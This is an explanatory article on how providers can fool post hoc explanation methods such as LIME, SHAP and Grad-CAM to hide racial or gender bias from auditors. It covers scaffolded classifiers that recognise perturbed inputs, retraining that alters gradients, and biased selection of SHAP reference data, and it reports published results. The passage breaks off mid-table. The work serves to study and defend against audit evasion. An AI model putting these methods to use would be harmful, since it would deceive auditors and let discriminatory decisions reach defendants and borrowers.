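# Manipulated explanations that win expert trust in biased models

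## What are post hoc explanations, and who might manipulate them?

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The most accurate models are often too complex for a person to understand. A post hoc method leaves such a model unchanged and reports, for instance, that an applicant's low income counted against the loan. LIME and SHAP are two such methods, prominent in research and practice. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 75% already used AI. Of those, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes international insurance guidance under which firms might deploy a complex model only alongside tools such as SHAP or LIME, taking the tools' limitations into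 account.

Manipulation becomes a concern when a model's provider, who runs and explains it, and its auditor, who must judge it, want different things. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a provider who wants to deploy a biased model for bail, parole or credit decisions. Customers and regulators can send the model cases and see its answers, may run explanation methods on it, and are unlikely to approve it if they find bias. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a readable imitation of its model that is fairer than the model itself. The paper defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values.

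Researchers constructed both scenarios rather than documenting real cases, but the motive for manipulation is ordinary enough. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that refuses a loan. The bank knows the applicant may use its explanation to contest the refusal, so it has no incentive to supply a revealing one. The paper contrasts this with a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer together with the doctors who will use it, where everyone gains from an accurate explanation.

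### The basic terms

A model takes in features, which are recorded facts about a case such as age, income or number of earlier arrests, and returns an output. It is a black box if its users see only the output, as when a judge receives the label "high risk" with no explanation of how the model calculated it.

A local explanation gives reasons for one decision, for example that a defendant's three earlier arrests raised the score. It often consists of attributions, which are numbers showing how much each feature contributed. A summary model imitates the whole black box with something short enough to read, such as a rule that any defendant with an open felony charge and a missed court date is high risk. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) write that local explanations suit someone who reviews every decision, while summary models suit someone who must approve a system before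 it runs unattended.

A sensitive feature is one that a decision should not rest on, such as race in a bail hearing. Lakkaraju and Bastani call such features "prohibited". A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a sensitive one. If postcode largely correlates with race in a city, a lender can delete the race column and still treat applicants differently by race.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation gives the same answer as the original model. A list of rules that agrees with a bail model on 95 defendants out of 100 has a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity depends only on whether the answers match, so rules based on postcode can match a model based on race where postcode and race are correlated.

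The unfairness gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of a given outcome. If a bank approves 70% of men and 55% of women, the gap is 15 points. Aïvodji and colleagues write it as

$$|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $s$ marks the group.

Much of the research tests these ideas on the same dataset of COMPAS scores and criminal records. COMPAS is a commercial score, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records for *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Researchers commonly use a version of this dataset with 6,172 defendants.

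COMPAS is fully a black box, since Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions and, as ProPublica reported, does not publish the calculations. Anyone can still compute the gap between Black and white defendants' scores. In a slightly larger sample, 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants (59%) and 854 of 2,454 white defendants (35%) received a medium or high score, a gap of 24 points. ProPublica based its own criticism on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored medium or high. These are different measures of fairness, and they can conflict. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, note that several standard criteria cannot all hold at once when the groups' underlying rates differ.

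The COMPAS records have known faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes a processing error that left too many reoffenders in some of the files, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice against using the data to demonstrate new fairness methods. The faults matter less for experiments like those of Slack and colleagues, who wrote the biased rule and so knew that race drove its answers.

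A gap in outcomes could arise because a model used race directly or because it used earlier arrests. The gap alone does not show which, so an auditor hopes to learn this from an explanation.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, not access to its internals. To explain why a model refused a particular loan applicant, LIME takes these steps.

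1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, called perturbed inputs. For tables of data it adds random noise to the feature values; for text it drops words.
2. It sends each copy to the black box and records the answer.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the real applicant, so that near copies count for more.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the weighted answers. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

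Formally, the explanation of a case $x$ is the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g), \qquad L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $G$ is the set of simple models allowed, $z$ is a perturbed input and $z'$ is the same input in a simplified form that people can read, such as a list of which words remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$. For this weight, Ribeiro and colleagues use $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. So LIME looks for a short linear formula that matches $f$ as closely as possible near $x$.

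When nobody interferes, LIME finds most of the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten features for any case, so that they knew the true list, and LIME found more than 90% of them. But LIME fits its explanation entirely to the model's answers to invented cases, some of which describe people who could hardly exist. A scaffolded classifier exploits this by wrapping a biased model so that it gives unbiased answers to the invented cases.

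### How SHAP works

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, treats the features as players in a game who jointly produce the decision, and divides the result among them with a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. For feature $i$ the attribution is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

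where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes on joining the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. An equivalent recipe is to put the features in random order, add them one at a time, and average the change that each makes on arrival.

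A model cannot usually run with features missing, so the method has to fill the gaps with something. The simplest choice is a reference case $x'$, for example a typical applicant, whose values stand in for every absent feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. Its attributions always add up to the decision minus the reference value:

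$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

Other versions average over many reference cases, and the average output then takes the place of $f(x')$.

For models with many features, the full sum takes too long to compute, so Kernel SHAP approximates it with a weighted linear regression on perturbed inputs. The procedure is the same as LIME's except for the weights, which are largest when nearly all or hardly any of the features keep their real values.

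### An honest example

Suppose a model outputs 1 ("high risk") exactly when race $R = 1$ and ignores a second, unrelated feature $U$. The defendant has $R = 1$ and $U = 1$, and the reference case is $(0,0)$. With two features, there are four sets to consider.

| Features present | Case sent to the model $(R,U)$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| R | (1, 0) | 1 |
| U | (0, 1) | 0 |
| R and U | (1, 1) | 1 |

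Each feature either arrives first or arrives second, and the formula gives both orders a weight of one half. Adding $R$ first moves the answer from 0 to 1. Adding it after $U$ also moves the answer from 0 to 1. So

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1, \qquad \phi_U=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

The attributions sum to 1, which is the decision (1) minus the reference value (0). A LIME-style linear fit to the same four cases also gives $R$ a coefficient of 1 and $U$ a coefficient of 0. From either result, an auditor learns that race accounts for the whole decision.

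Researchers expected post hoc explanations to help experts catch bias, because a lawyer who doesn't understand the model can still recognise that race should not be at the top of the list of features behind its decision. Slack and colleagues name detecting discriminatory bias as one of the primary uses of these explanations.

There was some evidence that post hoc explanations help people spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood on snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background. This time 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12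 to 25. No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the shift may come from the second look. The larger limitation here is that nobody had tampered with the classifier to fool LIME. Lakkaraju and Bastani dispute the assumption behind such methods that a high-fidelity explanation will reflect the model's biases.

### What a provider can control

A provider can manipulate an explanation by changing the model, changing the inputs to the explanation method, or choosing which explanation to show. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) survey over 50 papers in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* and sort attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both. Their list of common attacks also includes replacing the explanation itself.

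A provider can change the model in simpler ways than scaffolding. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) whose predictions agreed 94% of the time. For one patient, the two models agreed, but SHAP gave different explanations. A provider could train several models of similar accuracy and keep the one whose explanations look best. Bordt and colleagues point out that a code review might expose a deliberate attack, but an auditor would struggle to argue that the provider should have chosen a different ordinary model.

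The choice of reference case, one of the method's inputs, can change the attributions, as the two-feature example shows. If we replace the reference $(0,0)$ with $(1,0)$, another person for whom $R = 1$, then all four cases have $R = 1$, the model outputs 1 every time, and race receives an attribution of 0. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is now with someone of the same race, so race cannot explain any difference between the two people's results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that tabular data rarely offers a neutral reference, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the attributions.

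Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions has certain desirable properties, but their proof starts from a given $v$ and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses, leaves the choice of $v$ open. One common choice replaces the reference case with an average over people who share the known features. Suppose that $R$ and $U$ always coincide and that half the population has $R = 1$. Learning that either feature is 1 then moves the expected answer from 0.5 to 1, and learning the other adds nothing, so $R$ and $U$ get 0.25 each even though the model never uses $U$. The error can therefore also count against an innocent provider. When Sundararajan and Najmi applied this version to a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features, all seven received nonzero attributions.

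Even when the model and the data are fixed, a provider can choose which explanation to show. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to an income model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave the first feature a large share, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. The researchers argue that no objective standard determines which explanation is correct. A provider can choose among summary models in the same way, and the fairwashing algorithm of Aïvodji and colleagues generates many to pick from.

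How a provider can manipulate an explanation depends on who runs the explanation method. In the setting Slack and colleagues describe, auditors can run LIME or SHAP themselves with their own reference cases, so the provider can manipulate only the model. A bank that writes its own explanation for a refused applicant controls the model, the method and the reference cases, and the applicant sees one explanation of one decision, with nothing to compare it to.

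## How can a classifier hide race from LIME and SHAP?

The scaffolded classifier of Slack and colleagues applies one rule to real people and another to the perturbed inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. An auditor can therefore run either method correctly and still get a list of features that has little to do with how the model treats real defendants or borrowers. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the cars' software recognised emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during the test.

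### Telling invented cases from real ones

The disguise works because perturbed inputs look unlike real records. LIME randomly alters each column of a table separately, so its copies don't preserve the links between columns. In criminal records, for example, older defendants have had more time to collect arrests. Independent noise can produce a 19-year-old with fifteen earlier arrests, or someone with two and a half. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, compressed the numerical columns of the COMPAS data into two dimensions and plotted real defendants alongside LIME's altered copies. The copies formed a compact, roughly round cloud, while the real defendants trailed off in a long tail. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja made a similar chart and reasoned that if such a simple method shows the difference, other machine learning models can learn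 it too.

SHAP's inputs are harder to spot. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes them as splices of the person's record with a background record, so each value is ordinary on its own but the combination may not be. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use the example of a dataset with the size and price of houses. To explain a model's output for a large house, SHAP may replace the price with prices from other records, many of them low. An attacker can recognise a large house with a very low price as an input generated by SHAP.

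### The scaffolded classifier

A provider builds the disguise in four steps.

1. It takes a set of real records and makes perturbed copies of them by the same procedure that LIME or SHAP uses.
2. It labels the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", except for any copy that happens to coincide with a real record.
3. It trains a standard classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is the detector, for which Slack and colleagues used a random forest.
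4. It puts the detector in front of two models, the biased one and an innocent one, and lets the detector choose between them.

In symbols, the scaffolded classifier $e$ is

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ (the Greek letter psi) is a rule that uses only a decoy, meaning a harmless feature with no connection to the sensitive one.

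Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHLIME* that the provider needs only the outputs of $f$, not its internals, so the same wrapper works with any biased model. The provider also doesn't have to know when an audit takes place. In Carmichael and Scheirer's scenario (2022, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*), the provider has only the incoming cases to go on, and the detector sorts them one at a time.

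Suppose a Black defendant's record goes to this classifier. The detector classifies it as real, and $f$ labels the defendant high risk because of race. The auditor then uses LIME to explain the label. LIME creates altered copies of the record, 5,000 by default, and sends them all to the model. The detector marks them as artificial, so their outputs come from $\psi$ and depend only on the decoy. LIME fits its linear formula to these outputs. It gives more weight to copies close to the real record, but this doesn't help, since the close copies are artificial too. The formula may fit very well because $\psi$ is a simple rule, but it describes $\psi$ and not $f$, which labeled the defendant.

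### The two-feature example reworked

In the earlier example of race $R$ and an unrelated feature $U$, the defendant was $(1,1)$, the reference case was $(0,0)$, and SHAP gave race the full attribution of 1. Suppose the provider now wraps that model. The biased rule is $f=R$, the innocent rule is $\psi=U$, and the detector flags the two inputs that combine a value from the defendant with a value from the reference case.

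| Features present | Case sent to the model $(R,U)$ | Detector's verdict | Rule that answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | real | $f=R$ | 0 |
| R | (1, 0) | artificial | $\psi=U$ | 0 |
| U | (0, 1) | artificial | $\psi=U$ | 1 |
| R and U | (1, 1) | real | $f=R$ | 1 |

The Shapley formula averages the same two orders as before:

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0, \qquad \phi_U=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1$$

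Race now gets an attribution of 0 and the decoy gets 1. The attributions still add up to 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem. A linear fit to the four outputs also gives $R$ a coefficient of 0 and $U$ a coefficient of 1. But the model still labels this defendant high risk because of race, and it would do the same for any real defendant with $R=1$.

With only these two columns, no detector could tell artificial records from real ones, because a person with $R=1$ and $U=0$ is ordinary. In real data, the detector relies on the many other features. A record spliced from two defendants also mixes their ages, charges and earlier arrests, and an odd combination of these reveals that it is artificial, whatever its values for race and the decoy.

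### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In each, $f$ used one sensitive feature and nothing else.

| Dataset | Records | Biased rule $f$ | Decoy used by $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | high risk if the defendant is African American | a column of random zeros and ones |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | high crime if the white share of the population is low | a column of random zeros and ones |
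| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | good customer if the applicant is a man | the loan rate as a percentage of income |

On the first two datasets, they also ran a version in which $\psi$ used two random columns instead of one. They then counted how often each feature had the largest attribution, regardless of sign. When $f$ was not disguised, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked the sensitive feature first.

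When the classifier was disguised, LIME ranked the decoy feature first for every case in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, and for 91% of cases in German Credit. SHAP did better overall, but race or gender still lost first place in 84% of its explanations on COMPAS, 100% on Communities and Crime and 85% on German Credit. With two decoys, these figures fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime.

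Chauhan and colleagues later repeated the experiment on COMPAS and got nearly identical results, but they mostly reused the original code, so they checked that the numbers reproduce without running a fresh test. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) followed the same set-up on all three datasets and explained predictions for 618 defendants, 200 communities and 100 loan applicants.

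| Share of explanations (%) | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, decoy first: Slack and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| LIME, decoy first: Rawal and colleagues | 100 | 99.5 | 84 |
| SHAP, one decoy, sensitive feature not first: Slack and colleagues | 84 | 100 | 85 |
| SHAP, one decoy, sensitive feature not first: Rawal and colleagues | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| SHAP, two decoys, sensitive feature not first: Slack and colleagues | 67 | 71 | not run |
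| SHAP, two decoys, sensitive feature not first: Rawal and colleagues | 65 | 99 | not run |

The original and later LIME results agree closely. In the 16% of German Credit cases where Rawal and colleagues did not find the decoy ranked first, the top feature was another harmless one, never gender. The SHAP results vary more, especially on Communities and Crime with two decoys, where race ranked first in 29% of the original explanations and 1% of the later ones. The exact success rate against SHAP is therefore less certain than the finding that the disguise usually works.

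Race can also lose first place without being hidden, because an auditor who reads down the list may still find it second or third. When Saito and colleagues attacked LIME in the same way, the sensitive feature (race or gender) never came first on any of the three datasets, but it was in the top three in 43% of COMPAS explanations and 47% of German Credit ones. They counted nine features in each of these two datasets, so a feature ranked at random would reach the top three a third of the time. LIME therefore revealed the sensitive feature only somewhat more often than chance. SHAP revealed race more clearly in the COMPAS run of Rawal and colleagues with one decoy, where race came second in 55% of explanations and third in another 20%. An auditor who expects a bail model to ignore race would have reason to ask about that.

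### Why SHAP is harder to deceive

LIME has no counterpart to SHAP's adding-up rule, which Chauhan and colleagues list as local accuracy. LIME's linear formula only has to match the classifier on the perturbed inputs, so it can give the wrong answer for the person whose decision is being explained. The explanation can therefore leave out the influence of race on the real decision. SHAP has to include that influence in the total it divides among the features, so the provider has to move all of it onto the decoy.

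A decoy cannot always carry it. In the example above, the defendant's decoy value happened to agree with the biased decision. Suppose it doesn't. Let the defendant have $R=1$ and $U=0$, let the reference case have $R=0$ and $U=1$, and add an age column $A$ that neither rule uses and that also differs between the two. The detector catches all six mixed inputs, so $\psi=U$ answers each of them. The real defendant still gets 1 and the reference case still gets 0. The Shapley formula then gives

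$$\phi_R=\tfrac23, \qquad \phi_A=\tfrac23, \qquad \phi_U=-\tfrac13$$

Race receives two-thirds even though the detector made no mistakes. The decoy pointed towards low risk while the true answer was high risk, and because the values must add up to a fixed total, the other features make up the difference. They share it equally, so age receives as much as race. With $n$ features that all differ in this way, each feature other than the decoy gets $2/n$ and the decoy gets $-(n-2)/n$. For eight features, that is 0.25 each and $-0.75$ for the decoy. The decoy again has the largest value in magnitude, but race keeps a visible share.

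When the detector makes errors, race gets more of the attribution. If the detector in the original two-feature example mistakes $(1,0)$ for a real input, $f$ outputs 1 instead of 0, and race and the decoy each get an attribution of one half. If it mistakes both mixed inputs for real ones, race gets the full attribution of 1.

SHAP also puts the most weight on the inputs that are hardest to catch. Kernel SHAP weights an input that keeps $k$ of the person's $n$ features by

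$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja count seven features in the COMPAS data. With seven features, an input with one feature changed gets ten times the weight of an input with three changed. The input with one change is nearly identical to the real defendant's data, so a detector can easily mistake it for real, and each such mistake counts heavily in the explanation.

Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the detector tells real cases from perturbed inputs by averaging the shares of each that it identified correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 99% against LIME on all three datasets, but against SHAP it scored 82% on COMPAS, 85% on Communities and Crime and 71% on German Credit.

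Race is harder to hide with two decoys than with one because the decoys split the credit. Suppose the detector's errors leave race with 0.4 of a total of 1. A single decoy would get 0.6 and rank first, but two decoys with 0.3 each would both rank below race. This fits the drop from 84% to 67% on COMPAS. In the re-run by Rawal and colleagues, race came first in 1.9% of SHAP explanations with one decoy and 35% with two.

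### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also varied the quality of the detector, measured by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that really are artificial with the share of artificial inputs that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. LIME kept finding race until the detector reached an F1 of about 0.8 and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 and got worse gradually. Chauhan and colleagues saw the same pattern on COMPAS, with deception rising sharply above 0.75 for LIME and gradually from about 0.5 for SHAP. Their proposed fix, SHLIME, multiplies the two methods' attributions in the hope of combining LIME's late failure with SHAP's gradual one.

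Simple arithmetic explains LIME's abrupt failure. Suppose the detector catches a share $q$ of LIME's copies, whatever their values for race and the decoy. The classifier then answers with $U$ on that share and $R$ on the rest, so its average answer is $qU+(1-q)R$. LIME's linear fit gives the decoy a coefficient of about $q$ and race a coefficient of about $1-q$, so the decoy overtakes race once $q$ passes one half, at about the same point for almost everyone. (F1 differs from $q$, so the turning point need not fall at an F1 of 0.5.) SHAP depends mostly on a few heavily weighted inputs, and whether the detector catches them probably differs from one defendant to the next, which would produce a gradual rise.

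The way a method draws its inputs affects how well the attack works, as does the rule about totals. IME, another method that computes Shapley values, averages changes in the model's output over many samples without fitting a linear model. It is slower, but when Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested the same kind of attack on LIME, SHAP and IME, the attack was least effective against IME.

### Does the disguised model stay biased?

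The disguise is useful only if $e$ still behaves like $f$ on real people. Slack and colleagues tested this by measuring fidelity, the share of cases held back from training on which $e$ and $f$ gave the same answer. Fidelity was perfect against LIME but not against SHAP, and Carmichael and Scheirer later found the same shortfall against SHAP in a separate run.

| Agreement between $e$ and $f$ on real cases, SHAP version (%) | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
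|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | 91 | 80 | 75 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, one decoy | 93 | 83 | 97 |

Chauhan and colleagues describe the fidelity of the disguised models as near-perfect, which is right for LIME and too generous for SHAP.

The disagreements come from real inputs that the detector misclassifies as artificial and sends to the innocent rule $\psi$. On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, a $\psi$ that uses a single random decoy agrees with $f$ half the time by chance. Agreement of 91% therefore means that the detector sent about 18% of real defendants to $\psi$. Agreement of 75% means that it sent about half of the real communities to $\psi$, which is no better than guessing. Carmichael and Scheirer's 97% on Communities and Crime implies only about 6%. The large difference between the two runs suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researchers built the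 detector and the reference set.

The undisguised $f$ labels every Black defendant high risk and nobody else, so its unfairness gap is 100 points. If the detector misjudges 18% of defendants in each group and the coin toss labels both groups high risk at the same rate, the gap for $e$ is about 82 points. That is still more than three times the 24-point gap in the real COMPAS scores. Similarly, on Communities and Crime, the gap between communities with low and high white populations would fall to about 50 points in the original run. A provider who wraps a model to deceive SHAP gives up some of the bias it wanted to keep, and some real people's outcomes depend on an irrelevant column.

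The provider can adjust this trade-off through the detector's threshold. A detector that calls an input artificial only when it is nearly certain will send more real people's records to the biased model $f$, along with more of SHAP's inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested several thresholds on COMPAS against their own improved versions of the explanation methods. The methods exposed race more often when the threshold sent more inputs to the biased model.

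### What the experiments leave open

The biased models in these experiments were deliberately artificial. A rule that labels every Black defendant high risk and every other defendant low risk is the easiest case for an explanation method, since there is only one feature to find. LIME and SHAP failed on this rule, which is strong evidence against relying on them when the provider is hostile. But an auditor could suspect this model without either method, because counting high-risk labels by race would show a 100-point gap that the scaffold doesn't hide. The disguise matters most for a model whose gap is moderate and could have an innocent cause. If a model gave race some weight alongside permitted features, race would start with a smaller attribution and might be easier to push out of first place, but none of the experiments described here tested such a model.

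The decoys are also not very realistic. On two of the datasets, the main reason given for the decision was a column of random numbers. An auditor would want to know why a bail model used random numbers at all. The loan rate in German Credit is a more believable decoy, but the attack on LIME was slightly less successful there.

The disguise is much weaker than the percentages suggest against an auditor who runs SHAP on hundreds of cases. On COMPAS, Slack and colleagues failed to displace race in 16% of SHAP explanations. At that rate, about 100 of the 618 defendants in the re-run would have explanations with race at the top. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja remark that even a few such cases would be enough to raise an alarm about the model. A refused borrower who receives a single explanation has an 84% to 100% chance of seeing something else in first place, going by the original one-decoy results.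 Reading more LIME explanations would not help the auditor on COMPAS, because race never came first in them.

A detector also has to match the method it is meant to fool. Slack and colleagues trained separate detectors for LIME and SHAP and tested each against the method whose inputs it had learned to recognise. A provider who doesn't know which method an auditor will use would have to rely on features common to both methods' perturbed inputs, and these results don't show how well a single detector would work against both.

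Finally, the experiments involved no people. They show which feature a computer program ranked first, but not whether that ranking would deceive an auditor. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested that assumption with law students and a bail model.

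## Which other explanation methods can be manipulated?

Researchers have manipulated most of the common kinds of explanation. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks on rule summaries, heat maps, counterfactual explanations and explanations by example. Apart from the scaffolded classifier, the attacks fall into four kinds, which differ in what the provider has to control.

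| What the provider does | What it must control | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model to change its explanations | The model | Most of the model's answers |
| Selects SHAP's reference records | The data the auditor receives | The model and the gap between groups |
| Shows one of several valid explanations | The choice of explanation | The model |
| Invents an explanation for each request | The whole explanation | The model |

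### Retraining the model

Heat maps explain an image classifier by colouring the pixels that mattered most to its answer. Many rely on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Two models can give the same answers but have quite different gradients, just as two curves can pass through the same points at different slopes.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, used this freedom against three networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They continued the training with a combined penalty,

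$$L = L_C + \lambda L_F$$

where $L_C$ punishes wrong answers, $L_F$ punishes heat maps that differ from what the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In one version the attacker wants the heat at the edge of the picture, whatever the picture shows. Against Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, this version succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 test photographs, depending on the network. The network's first guess became about 2 points less accurate. A more ambitious version tried to swap the heat maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures containing both. It worked about 95% of the time on one network and almost never on another.

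Heo and colleagues tested whether the retrained networks really used different pixels by disturbing pixels in order of importance and measuring how much the predictions worsened. Following the original heat map's order worsened the original and retrained networks' predictions about equally, so both still relied on the same parts of the picture. Following the manipulated heat map's order did less damage than a random order. They also found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture, resisted manipulation. Fooling it convincingly lowered top-five accuracy by about 10 points, against about 1 point for the other methods.

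Their example with tabular data was a single illustration, in which race and sex disappeared from the explanation of an income model. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, tested the idea systematically on four datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. They retrained small neural networks with the penalty

$$L' = L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_{X_{:,j}}L\bigr\rVert_1$$

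Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $n$ is the number of training records, and the last term, weighted by $\alpha = 3$, adds up how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the sensitive feature $j$. The result carried over to six explanation methods, although the penalty targets only gradients. On Adult Income, a dataset of US census records, retraining cut the number of people for whom LIME ranked gender among the five most important features from about 4,029 to about 29. For SHAP, the number fell from 3,821 to almost none.

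Accuracy on new cases fell by 2 to 3 points on three of the datasets and by 4 to 6 on German Credit. More predictions changed than these drops reflect. On COMPAS, the retrained model gave a different answer for 18% to 19% of defendants, but new correct answers offset most of the new mistakes.

It is also unclear how far the retraining hid the use of gender and how far it removed it. The penalty only makes the model flat in the immediate neighbourhood of each record. Suppose a model codes women as $s=0$ and men as $s=1$, and its output is

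$$f(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(s-0.5)}}$$

The output is almost 0 for women and almost 1 for men, yet the gradient at either value is only about 0.001, so a gradient method would give gender little importance. LIME and SHAP also test values farther away and should detect the step between 0 and 1. Since they too ranked gender low, the retrained models probably did rely on it less. Dimanov and colleagues argue that the models still used it, because they were more accurate than models given the same value of the sensitive feature for everyone. The lower attributions did not correspond to consistent changes in group outcomes, since some fairness measures improved after the retraining and others got worse.

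*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) approaches the problem through geometry. As with the scaffolded classifier, the provider changes the model only away from real records, which occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs called the data manifold. Suppose again that race $R$ and another feature $U$ always coincide, and consider the models

$$g(R,U)=R+c\,(U-R)$$

For any real person, these models give the same output whatever the value of $c$, because $U-R$ is 0. But the gradient is $1-c$ for race and $c$ for the other feature, so a provider that sets $c=1$ makes race look irrelevant. The paper's fix keeps only the part of the explanation that lies along the manifold. In this example, real people differ only along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and projecting the gradient onto that line gives each feature one half for every $c$. The provider can no longer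 change the explanation by choosing $c$, though the auditor still cannot tell race from its perfect proxy. For data with many dimensions, such as photographs, estimating the manifold takes a lot of computation.

### Choosing the reference data

A company that cannot retrain its model may still control the data an auditor works with. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) imagine an auditor who has found that a company's model favours one group. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features that differ between the groups. To check, the auditor runs SHAP on members of the disadvantaged group, uses members of the favoured group as reference cases, and averages the attributions. The averages add up to the gap, so the average for the sensitive feature measures how much of the gap comes from the model using that feature directly.

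The company cites privacy and hands over only a sample of records from each group. This need not look suspicious, since some SHAP software itself cuts large reference sets down to 100 random records. The company samples the disadvantaged group honestly. For the favoured group it gives each record $z_j$ a weight $\omega_j$, which is its chance of entering the sample, by solving

$$\min_{\omega}\;\beta\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j)+\lambda\,W(\omega)$$

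Here $\Phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's average attribution when $z_j$ is the only reference case, and $\beta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the sign of the honest attribution. $W$ measures how much the model's outputs on the weighted records differ from its outputs on the whole group. A larger $\lambda$ makes the manipulation harder to detect but weaker. The company tries many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the strongest manipulation that the auditor's statistical tests would catch less than 10% of the time.

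In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the sensitive feature's attribution fell by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank marketing dataset, and about 50% on Adult Income and on Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests, which compared the outputs in the sample with the outputs the company had already disclosed for everyone, consistently failed to detect the fraud.

An attribution can be wrong even when the outputs look right. Suppose a model labels a defendant high risk only if the defendant is Black and has an earlier arrest. An auditor explains such a defendant's label by comparing the defendant with white reference defendants.

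| White reference defendant | Model's answer for that person | Attribution to race | Attribution to the arrest |
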